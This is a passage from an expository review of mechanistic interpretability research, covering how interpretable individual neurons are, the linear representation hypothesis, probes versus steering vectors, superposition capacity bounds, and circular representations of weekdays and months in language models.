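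In the same model, a car detector also appeared to spread its output over several dog neurons, and researchers thought this stored "car" in a combination that later neurons could read out. Cammarata, who found the circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, now says that no later neuron reads out that combination and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

Cammarata then retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. In the last layer, 99–100% of the new version's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none of the original's. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the small ones used broader concepts instead of mixing more unrelated ones. A small network might have one neuron for cars, where a larger one has several for different kinds of car. If lack of space forced networks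 to mix unrelated concepts, the small versions should have done so more.

The evidence for language models is more tentative. Cammarata's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. These percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single function. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines.

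Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires new uses by extending old ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is reasonable, so the combination is not arbitrary, but a person who knew only that the neuron detects "iy" would not predict that it responds to "do it yourself". Recursive generalization can therefore explain why several uses share a neuron even where no short description covers them. However, most pairs of concepts are connected by some chain of associations, so finding such a chain after training is much weaker evidence than watching the neuron develop during training, as Cammarata did.

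*Media Monitor* relays both praise and criticism of the essay from the same article. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken the claims too far, that the work was not a full solution, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

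Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% are compatible, because a person could identify the main function of nearly every neuron and still be unable to explain how thousands of them together produce an answer. Potts's complaint fairly described the evidence available in October, since the figures for language models came from preliminary audits.

### Testing descriptions of neurons

Goodfire's technical study followed in November. Tigges and colleagues, with Cammarata among them, examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many separate MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The neurons are also more complicated than the ReLU kind. Each one computes

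SiLU(g·h) × (u·h)

where h is the residual stream, g and u are two lists of weights, and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The first factor acts as a gate: it is close to zero when g·h is strongly negative. The second can have either sign, so the neuron can be strongly active in a positive or a negative sense, which is why researchers distinguish two poles.

Tigges and colleagues tested how many neurons matter at a time by setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts to zero on each forward pass. The model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme activations, those above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

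The study next examined how many different functions a neuron has. It traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later neurons use its output, then grouped these small circuits into modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. This is a more demanding test of single meaning than sorting texts by topic, because it separates a neuron's uses by their role in the computation. Judging whether neurons are special in this respect requires comparing them with other directions, and the study includes random-direction baselines.

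Finally, the researchers tested whether short descriptions predict a neuron's behaviour. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given these descriptions, a judge model distinguished passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is the easier form of the test, because an overly broad description can still do well.

To test the simulation's effect on the network, the researchers removed a neuron, which damages the model's predictions, and put the judge's simulated activations in its place. These repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired, but this figure applies only where the neuron is highly active. The judge could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be hard to do with an inaccurate description.

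Two replies question how far these results extend. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. For each model, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons it must keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, the necessary share of neurons fell as models grew. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons rose:

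| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Even if the share of neurons is small, a person who wants to follow what a network does on one token still has to account for 286,000 of them. The result doesn't contradict the claim that each neuron has a short description, but it shows that describable parts can add up to an explanation too long for anyone to read, which extends the compression view's point to a larger scale.

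Goodfire's test had also left untouched the one expert in each layer that processes every token. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, compared with Goodfire's count of 7.8% of the chosen experts' neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, keeping 12% was enough to stay within the same limit.

The other reply concerns the texts used to test explanations. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that explanations are most valuable where a model might behave in new and unexpected ways, so results on familiar text are the least informative. The post suggests testing on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, nonsense strings, system prompts, and prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. It also proposes, as a standard, that we should learn more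 about the model's behaviour from an explanation than from reading the prompt.

Comparisons of neurons with other units give mixed results. Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do, which removes one of the main reasons for training a sparse autoencoder. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons in AlexNet, an image model from 2012, with principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. It found that explanations based on neurons captured less of the network's function and were harder for people to understand. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so this result is compatible with Cammarata's view that newer architectures have more readable neurons, but it counts against any general claim that neurons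 are the natural units of neural networks.

### What a neuron writes

Most descriptions of neurons cover what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what neurons contribute to the output. This contribution is simpler in one respect, because it can vary only in strength and sign. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream, however varied its inputs are.

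One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B is active in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases, it contributes "John". Judged by these inputs alone, the neuron would seem to have two unrelated meanings. An automated description of when it activates doesn't mention the name.

To read a neuron's output vector, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It is a way to find out which words a model is inclined to say because of a vector in one of its middle layers. The difficulty is that later layers transform the vector before it affects the choice of the next token. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, describes the procedure as nudging the residual stream at one layer and recording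 how the final layer moves. A table of such responses is called a Jacobian. Each entry is the change in one number of the final activation per unit of change in one number at the earlier layer. Averaging over many positions and prompts gives a single matrix J for the layer. The scores for a vector w are then

U J w

where U is the unembedding, the matrix that turns a final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

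Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, a neuron writes w = (1, −1), and the rows of J are (1, 0.5) and (0, 2). Then Jw = (0.5, −2). If the unembedding's row for "John" is (1, −1) and its row for "Mary" is (0, 1), "John" gets a score of 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 and "Mary" gets −2. The neuron therefore promotes "John" when its activation is positive and "Mary" when it is negative, because adding −w instead of w changes the sign of both scores.

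With this method, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Whether a neuron seems interpretable thus depends on whether we examine its inputs or its effects, because it can respond to several unrelated kinds of input and still make one recognisable contribution. The label "John" describes the neuron's effect in both prompts, but we would also need to describe its inputs to predict when it will be active.

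The finding does not imply that every neuron has one meaning. As worded, it allows a neuron to promote one concept when positive and an unrelated one when negative, since the neuron never adds both at once. The J-lens expresses everything in tokens, so it is best suited to contributions that correspond to words the model might say. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish the representations that a model can readily put into words from a much larger amount of automatic processing. Because J is an average, it can also be wrong about a particular context. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute very noisy values that corrupt the average. Their improved version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations, computes a Jacobian for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readings.

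Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, also read neurons through the vocabulary, but they often found several components where Shone and Dunlap's result would suggest one. Without running the model on any text, their method projects a neuron's weights onto the vocabulary and looks for rotations that make a few tokens stand out sharply from the rest. This splits single neurons into several "vocabulary channels". Descriptions that combine a neuron's channels beat descriptions based on its activations by a factor of two to three. Both studies found that a neuron's weights contain information missing from the texts that activate it. But they count different things, since a neuron may have several channels without contributing unrelated concepts in the same case.

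Shone and Dunlap addressed two other common objections to studying neurons: that the representation of a concept seems to change from layer to layer, which would make a description from one layer useless in the next, and that facts are spread over many neurons. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. They also confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but found that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can understand the individual neurons even though none of them holds the fact by itself.

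In Shone and Dunlap's companion study, neurons chosen for both their inputs and their outputs detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. When used as steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods. This is consistent with neurons being easier to understand from their outputs than from their inputs.

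## What it means to encode a concept linearly

Neurons, probe directions and dictionary elements are all directions, and researchers often justify studying them by citing the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 2 new papers that used the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025. These papers differ in whether they use the term for a claim about every feature in a network or only a few, and in whether the claim is about reading a concept or changing it.

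### Strong and weak versions

The usual wording, that networks represent features as directions, comes from Elhage and colleagues' work on superposition. In a 2024 essay, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith pointed out that this can mean either that all the features a network uses are directions (the strong reading) or that some are (the weak reading). Smith thought the weak reading was well supported and the strong one much more speculative.

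A single counterexample refutes the strong version, and researchers have found several. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Supporters can still defend the strong version by changing what counts as a feature, which Smith described as a common move in a comment on the essay.

The weak version, that networks encode some concepts linearly, is almost impossible to refute. Finding a concept that is encoded non-linearly doesn't contradict it. It would be false only if no network had any linear feature, and one good example rules that out. But we can't use the weak version to predict whether the next feature we examine will be linear. Lee and colleagues give the example of gender. One study tested whether a direction turns "king" into "queen", and another looked at gender bias in sentences about nurses. Both studies called the feature gender, but a result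 in one doesn't establish the same result in the other. Results may not carry over to new models either.

### Reading a concept and changing it

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three claims about a two-valued concept such as male/female:

- Subspace: the differences "woman" − "man", "queen" − "king" and so on all point the same way.
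- Measurement: a linear probe can read the concept's value.
- Intervention: adding a certain vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

They study the last step of a language model, where the model has turned the context into a vector λ and compares it with a vector γ(y) for each word y in its vocabulary. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)), so

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

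The difference between the two word vectors is therefore already a linear probe for the context. If all male–female pairs differ in the same direction, one probe direction works for all of them. This shared direction connects the subspace claim to the measurement claim.

The vector that changes a concept is generally different from the probe for it. Suppose a vocabulary has four words in two dimensions: "king" at (0, 0), "queen" at (1, 0), "King" at (1, 1) and "Queen" at (2, 1). The gender difference is (1, 0), which is the probe for gender, and the capitalisation difference is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to λ raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 1, but it also raises those of "King" over "king" by 1. Adding (1, −1) instead raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 1 without changing those of "King" over "king", so it steers gender alone.

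To convert one into the other, we need to choose an inner product, a rule for multiplying two vectors that also defines lengths and angles. The model's predictions don't single one out. We could multiply every word vector by an invertible matrix A and every context vector by the inverse of A's transpose, and all the products λ·γ(y) would stay the same while the angles between word vectors changed. Park and colleagues therefore choose a rule that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently, as gender and capitalisation can. They call such concepts causally separable and the rule a causal inner product. The one they use is

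⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, with every word in the vocabulary counted equally. They derive it by assuming that a random word's value on one concept tells us almost nothing about its value on a separable one. Other causal inner products are possible, and they have no principle for preferring this one.

For the four words, Cov(γ)⁻¹ has the rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). The causal inner product of (1, 0) and (1, 1) is then 0, as it should be. Multiplying the probe (1, 0) by the matrix gives (4, −4), which is four times the steering vector. The causal inner product joins the three claims because the common difference between word pairs acts as a probe, and the matrix turns it into a steering vector.

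Park and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, using 27 concepts. For 26 of them, the concept's word pairs lined up with a common direction more closely than random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. The French–Spanish direction separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, but the male–female direction did not. Given "Long live the", the model's most likely next word was "king". After they added enough of the male–female steering vector, the most likely word became "queen", and "king" dropped out of the top five.

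The theory covers only the final layer, since it depends on how the model compares λ with the word vectors. It also needs pairs of single tokens that differ in just one concept. Nguyen and Leng (2025) point out in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that a concept like truthfulness has no such pairs.

Part of the evidence is also disputed. Most of the 27 concept vectors were nearly perpendicular to each other, as the theory predicts for separable concepts, but *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports the same pattern practically everywhere, even where it should not occur. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway, and rescaling by the inverse covariance can make them more so. The steering results are better evidence, because a random vector would be unlikely to turn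 "king" into "queen".

The difference between probes and steering vectors matters beyond the final layer. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) explains that researchers tend to treat the two as the same kind of object because they store both as lists of d numbers. They compare them by the angle between them, or add a probe's weights to an activation as if they were a steering vector. Both practices assume an inner product, usually without stating it. The paper finds a related problem in a well-known study of how models refuse requests. The study added a vector to activations, which depends on the vector's length, and separately removed each activation's component along that vector, which depends only on its direction. Both interventions worked, but they support different claims, and the study presented them together as evidence for a single refusal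 direction.

### A version that can be wrong

Lee and colleagues propose a definition that someone could test and find false. It requires the researcher to fix:

- a model M
- a location l in the model, such as the residual stream after layer 10
- a distribution D of inputs
- a feature, given by its possible values and a function y(x) that assigns the correct value to each input x
- a loss ℓ, which scores the probe's errors, and a tolerance ε

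Let h(x) be the activation at l. The definition then has two parts. The first, representation formation, holds if there are a matrix W and an offset b such that

E[ℓ(W h(x) + b, y(x))] ≤ ε

where E is the average over inputs drawn from D. The second, representation use, applies only if the first holds. The researcher specifies an intervention on h(x), and the model uses the representation if the intervention changes the output in the way that a change in the feature should.

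For the day of the week, the loss could be 1 for a wrong day and 0 for the right one. With a tolerance of 0.05, the formation claim is that some linear probe predicts the right day for at least 95% of the sentences in D. To test whether the model uses this encoding, we could take sentences about Tuesday, change the activation so that it encodes Friday, and see whether the model's answer for "the day after tomorrow" changes from Thursday to Sunday.

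The two parts resemble Harding's criteria of information and use, except that the probe must be linear. As with any probe, a tolerance is hard to interpret without a control task for comparison. For example, with a tolerance of 0.3, ELMo would count as linearly representing the random word tags in Hewitt and Liang's control task.

A linear probe can sometimes read a concept from a network's activations even though the network doesn't use it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes smaller versions of Othello-GPT. The smallest, with one layer, made legal moves about 95% of the time, and linear probes could read the state of the board from its activations. But interventions indicated that one-layer models did not use this information to choose their moves. A model with four layers did use it.

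### How the answer depends on the feature and the data

The best-known reversal comes from the original Othello-GPT. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, found that non-linear probes could read the board from its activations but linear probes did poorly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels. They labelled each square as the current player's, the opponent's or empty, rather than black, white or empty.

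| Probe | First layer (%) | Best layer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 62.2 | 75.0 |
| Non-linear: black, white or empty | 63.4 | 98.7 |
| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 90.9 | 99.6 |

The relation between the two sets of labels explains the gap. Suppose the network stores +1 in one direction if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and +1 in another if it is Black's turn and −1 if it is White's. The disc is black exactly when the two signs match. This is the same code as in the earlier example of allies and opponents, which no linear probe can read. The 75% is also little better than guessing disc colours. Nearly half the squares are empty on average over a full game, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 73%.

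A researcher who can redefine a feature after a probe fails may eventually find a definition that works, so it matters that Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the network's activations. They added the "mine" or "yours" direction at each layer to flip a disc, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the intervention and 0.12 with the earlier method, which used non-linear probes and repeated small adjustments.

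The natural way to define a feature isn't always obvious. If a neuron's activation is the square of the distance between two objects, it encodes distance non-linearly but encodes squared distance linearly, and squared distance is the quantity used in Newton's law of gravitation.

The choice of inputs also affects what the evidence can show. In the second half of the game, Othello-GPT often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the completely correct board, which suggests that it has other ways to find moves late in the game. Interventions on the board still worked in this half, with 0.11 errors against 1.99, so the network uses its board throughout the game. Evidence from openings alone would not have revealed any such other methods.

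Accuracy on analogy questions, such as "man is to king as woman is to …", depends heavily on the test set. According to Lee and colleagues, GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, was initially 75% accurate on such questions, but less than 30% accurate on BATS, a larger benchmark that covers more kinds of relation. Park and colleagues took 22 of their 27 concepts from BATS and found nearly all of them linear. They used a newer model, but their test was also less strict. It required word pairs to line up better than random pairs do, whereas an analogy test counts an answer as right only if a sum such as "king" − "man" + "woman" lands closer to the right word than to any other.

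Training data may explain part of the variation between concepts. Lee and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Merullo and colleagues, which looked for relations in which a single linear map takes the activation for a subject, such as a country, to the activation for the matching object, such as its capital. In the language models GPT-J and OLMo 7B, such maps tended to exist when the subject and object often occurred together in the training data, as countries and capitals do. They tended not to exist for rarer pairs, such as companies and their CEOs. Earlier work had found that models could learn both kinds of fact well, so a failure to learn the rarer ones does not fully explain the difference. The evidence is a correlation, and nobody has shown that frequent co-occurrence causes the linearity.

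### Storing features and reading them

A network can store features linearly without making them linearly readable. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines linear storage and linear reading separately. Storage is linear if the activation is a sum z₁a₁ + … + zₘaₘ, where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and aᵢ is its storage vector. Reading is linear if every feature has a probe vector bᵢ whose dot product with the activation is within a tolerance ε of zᵢ.

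The triangle of three features in a plane shows the difference. Suppose each feature has strength 0 or 1 and at most two are active. The seven possible combinations give seven different activations, so a look-up table could recover the strengths exactly. A linear probe can't, because even the best probe vector for the first feature gives a strength that is off by two-thirds on some combinations.

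The number of dimensions d that a network needs to represent m features, with at most k active at once, depends on whether the decoder is linear. With a non-linear decoder, d is of order k log(m/k), a classical result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Garg and colleagues proved that a linear decoder needs more dimensions, at least of order (k²/log k) log(m/k), and that order k² log m is enough.

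To show that k² log m is enough, they use each feature's storage vector as its own probe and choose the vectors at random, with every coordinate either 1/√d or −1/√d. The product of two such vectors is usually close to zero. The probability that it exceeds μ in size is at most 2 exp(−dμ²/2), which falls so quickly as d grows that even among a huge number of pairs there need not be a single bad one. If every product is below ε/k, then k active features can disturb a reading by less than ε in total. Working this out gives

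d = 4k² ln m / ε²

The proof that nearly this many are necessary has to cover every possible choice of storage and probe vectors. Put the products bᵢ·aⱼ into a table with m rows and m columns. The diagonal entries must be close to 1 so that each probe detects its own feature, and the other entries measure interference. The vectors have only d coordinates, so the table has rank at most d, meaning that every row is a combination of at most d of the rows. A theorem by Noga Alon shows that a table with ones on its diagonal and small entries everywhere else must have high rank. If d is too small, every group of m/(4k + 1) features must therefore contain a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. With a million features and k = 10, each such group has about 24,400 features.

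Features and their interference form a graph, with a point for each feature and a line between each pair that interferes. Turán's theorem implies that if every large group of points contains a line, the graph must have many lines. Some probe therefore has interference from at least 2k features. At least k of these shift its reading in the same direction, and when those k are active together, the error exceeds ε.

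Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, replies that the factor k² comes from insisting on every possible combination of features. In a typical combination, much of the interference cancels out. With random directions and no noise, it is enough for a given set of k active features to have

d = (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

where δ is the probability that some reading is off by ε or more. With ε = 0.5, which is just enough to tell strength 1 from strength 0, and δ = 1%, the two formulas give:

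| Features | Active at once | Dimensions, all combinations | Dimensions, typical combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 22,100 | 1,530 |
| 1 million | 20 | 88,400 | 3,060 |
| 1 billion | 10 | 33,200 | 2,080 |

On either count, a representation can hold a thousand times as many features with little difficulty, but having more of them active at once is much harder. The lower figures are based on random directions, and the directions of trained features may not be random. Related features that often appear together may have similar directions, in which case their interference would not cancel out.

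The proofs also show that linear reading requires a feature's storage vector to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' probe vectors, but not to their storage vectors. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which all the storage vectors point in nearly the same direction and all the probe vectors cluster around a different direction, yet every feature is still readable. This can't happen if all the vectors have length close to one. If their lengths are unrestricted, two features can have similar storage directions without interfering.

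### Do linear layers favour linear features?

The standard explanation for why networks encode features linearly is their architecture. Elhage and colleagues argued that if an earlier layer stores a feature as a direction, a neuron can respond to it in a single step by having weights that point the same way. The neuron would need other neurons to help decode a non-linear code. Nanda and colleagues add that one matrix multiplication lets each neuron pick out a different set of linear features. Vompa gives error tolerance as another reason, since a small error in a linear code changes a feature's strength only slightly, while in a code that identifies each feature by a number it could turn one feature into another.

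This explains why linear codes are convenient, but other codes may not take much more computation to read. In the code for allies and opponents, two numbers x and y are each 1 or −1 and are equal only for allies. Two ReLU neurons in a single MLP layer can tell the cases apart. One computes ReLU(x − y), the other computes ReLU(y − x), and their sum is 0 for allies and 2 for opponents. Vompa also cites a proof that transformers can carry out step-by-step non-linear decoding, so they could pack features too densely for any linear probe to read.

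The argument also lacks a distinction between storing a feature and reading it. A neuron can select a stored feature only if interference from other features is small. Garg and colleagues proved that keeping it small takes more dimensions than storage alone. Adding an offset and a ReLU to the probe does not substantially change this for features that are either present or absent.

In experiments, probes and steering usually work best in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues cite a study of traits such as sycophancy and refusal in which both worked best at layer 15 of 28. If linear reading were the main cause of linear features, we might expect the clearest ones in the final layer, where the model compares its activation with the word vectors using dot products. Theoretical work also predicts linear structure there, and Lee and colleagues list the mismatch between theory and experiment as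 an open problem.

A network's design also cannot explain why it encodes only some concepts linearly. GPT-J processes countries and companies with the same layers, but its map from country to capital is linear and its map from company to CEO is not. An explanation has to include something that differs between the two, such as how often the terms occur together in the training data. Another line of work derives linear structure from what a network must do to generalise to new combinations of concepts.

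## Features that need several dimensions or a non-linear code

When a network encodes a concept as one direction, the concept can vary only along a line. This suits gender or the size of a number, but not the days of the week, which start again after Sunday. Researchers often call any concept without its own direction "non-linear", but the word covers two different situations. In the first, the concept needs several dimensions, but it lies in a fixed subspace and is still one term in the sum that makes up the activation. The best-known example is the days of the week arranged in a circle in a plane. In the second, which is rarer, no fixed subspace isolates the concept, for instance because vectors in the same direction mean different things at different lengths.

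### One feature in a plane, or two

Any two directions span a plane, so a concept laid out in two dimensions may be one two-dimensional feature or just two ordinary ones. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a definition that tells these apart. For them, a feature f assigns a point in some number of dimensions to every input on which it is active. The feature is reducible if we can rotate and shift the axes so that its coordinates split into two groups, a and b, that meet at least one of these conditions:

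- Separable: a and b are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b).
- Mixture: on some of the inputs b is always zero, so these inputs need fewer dimensions, and the remaining inputs lie elsewhere. This happens when a and b are really two features that never occur together.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift achieves either. Real activations are too noisy to meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues also defined two indices that measure how close a feature comes. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two groups over all rotations:

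S(f) = min I(a; b)

The mixture index looks for a narrow band that contains as many of the points as possible:

M(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

Here v sets the direction of the band, c its position, and ε its width relative to the typical size of v·f + c. An irreducible feature has a high S and a low M. For simple shapes we can work out both, here with ε = 0.1:

| Feature | S (bits) | M |
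|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional Gaussian cloud | 0 | 0.08 |
| One-hot code for three equally common dog breeds | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Seven equally spaced points on a circle | 1.95 | 0.29 |
| Evenly filled circle | unbounded | 0.22 |

A Gaussian cloud is separable because its two coordinates are independent once the axes line up with the oval it forms. A one-hot code, which gives each breed its own axis, with a 1 on that axis and zeros on the others, is a mixture. Its three points form a triangle, and a line through two of the corners contains two-thirds of the data. A circle is neither separable nor a mixture, because however we turn the axes, one coordinate leaves at most two possibilities for the other, and no narrow band contains most of the points.

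Engels and colleagues give latitude and longitude as an example of a separable pair, since the two often occur together but vary independently. The coordinates of real places are only roughly independent. Towns at 45 degrees north are spread across North America, Europe and Asia, while those at 45 degrees south are nearly all in Patagonia and New Zealand. The index for a set of place names therefore depends on which places are in it.

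Seven exact points on a circle, one for each day of the week, are a borderline case. A line through any two of them contains 2/7 of the data, so they count as a mixture under the strict definition. The representation is strictly irreducible only if the network also uses the space between the days, filling in the circle.

Engels and colleagues used the definition to revise the superposition hypothesis, replacing single directions with subspaces. An activation is then

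x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

where each fᵢ is a short list of coordinates for one irreducible feature and the columns of the matrix Vᵢ span that feature's subspace. The subspaces are nearly perpendicular, meaning that a vector of length one from any of them has a product of at most δ with a vector of length one from another. The revision is stricter than the original, because one can always write a multi-dimensional feature as a sum of one-dimensional ones, but not every such sum divides into irreducible groups. There is still room for a number of features that grows exponentially with the size of the activation. However, the growth that Engels and colleagues could guarantee is much slower when features have more dimensions, and their upper limit is so much higher that the real cost of an extra dimension is unknown.

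### Calculating with a circle of weekdays

Number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and put day k at the point

(cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7)

If a network represents the days of the week as evenly spaced points on a unit circle, with Monday at (1, 0), then Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Saturday is at (−0.22, −0.97). Going forward one day is a rotation by 360/7 degrees, or about 51.4 degrees. Going forward two days from Saturday is a rotation by 102.9 degrees, which takes (−0.22, −0.97) to Monday at (1, 0). If the network stored the days as the numbers 0 to 6 along a line, Saturday plus two would be 7, which doesn't correspond to a day, and the network would need a separate step to wrap 7 around to 0.

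No single vector takes every day on the circle to the next day, unlike the vector that turns "king" into "queen". The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), gives (−1.28, 1.22). The angle of this point is still closest to Thursday's, but has shifted towards Wednesday's instead of Friday's.

A linear probe can still pick out each day. Tuesday's projection onto its own direction is 1, Monday's and Wednesday's are 0.62, and those of the other four days are negative, so a threshold of 0.8 isolates Tuesday. The same works for every day. We would therefore expect seven accurate linear probes whether the days have seven separate directions or lie on a circle.

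Probing for groups of days is more informative. A straight line across the circle's plane can separate Saturday and Sunday, or any other run of consecutive days, from the rest, but it cannot separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday. If the days had seven perpendicular directions, one for each day, a linear probe could pick out any group. So if a linear probe on the whole activation can separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday, the activation must contain more about the weekday than its position on the circle.

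### How researchers found the circles

Engels and colleagues searched for such features by using the tendency of sparse autoencoders to break curves into pieces. Two dictionary elements could span the plane of a circle, but the autoencoder would then need both for most points, which the sparsity penalty discourages. It is more likely to learn many elements that point to different places on the circle, with neighbouring elements having similar directions.

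Engels and colleagues therefore first grouped dictionary elements with similar directions into clusters. For each cluster, they rebuilt the activations from its elements alone, plotted the results along their principal components and calculated the two indices. In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each lay in the right order around a circle. In Mistral 7B, days and months also formed circles. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured how strongly the feature was active, which changed the circle's radius, so the full shape was closer to a cone.

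According to *Notes on Geometry Papers*, most clusters in GPT-2 had a separability index below 0.2 and a mixture index above 0.4, which suggests that they were reducible. When Engels and colleagues combined the two indices into one score, the clusters for days, years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000. With another way of combining them, the months fell to 105th. The researchers had already picked out these three clusters by eye, so the ranking mainly confirms that the indices match human judgement. They didn't know why they had found so few other interpretable features of this kind. Perhaps few exist, or perhaps most have more than two dimensions and don't show up in a flat plot.

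### Do models use the circles?

The two indices are purely statistical, so they cannot show that a circle affects the model's output. Engels and colleagues tested for this effect with 49 questions like "Two days from Monday is" and 144 like "Four months from January is".

| Model | Weekday questions right (of 49) | Month questions right (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
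| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 did about as well as guessing, even though it has both circles. So a model can arrange the days in a circle without being able to calculate with them.

For Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the researchers intervened on the activation at the word for the starting day or month. They fitted a linear map from the activation's first five principal components to a circle, moved the activation to the point for a different day or month, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the questions. They did this 294 times for weekdays and 1,584 times for months. In early layers, the change had almost as much effect on the answer as replacing the entire activation, and usually more than replacing all five principal components. Because everything outside the plane was set to its average, this shows that the position on the circle is enough to determine which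 day or month the model starts from. The model may also use other information about the day or month when it is present.

In layer 8 of Mistral, intervening on the fitted plane raised the new answer's score to an average of 2.58 above the original answer's. The plane from the sparse autoencoder, which was found without using these questions, gave a gap of 2.01. The autoencoder's plane also carried over better to other layers. In layer 6, it still gave a gap of 2.32, while the fitted plane had no effect. The researchers also moved activations in layer 5 to points at many angles and distances from the centre, and the resulting answers suggested that the angle encodes the day.

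The interventions show where the model reads the starting day, but not that it adds days by rotating the circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B instead works out such answers, like the month six months after August, with the same neurons and base-10 representation it uses for ordinary sums, and converts the result back to a circle only in late layers.

### The number helix

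That base-10 representation is itself made of circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers below 100. They modelled the activation for a number a as a matrix C times a list of nine values:

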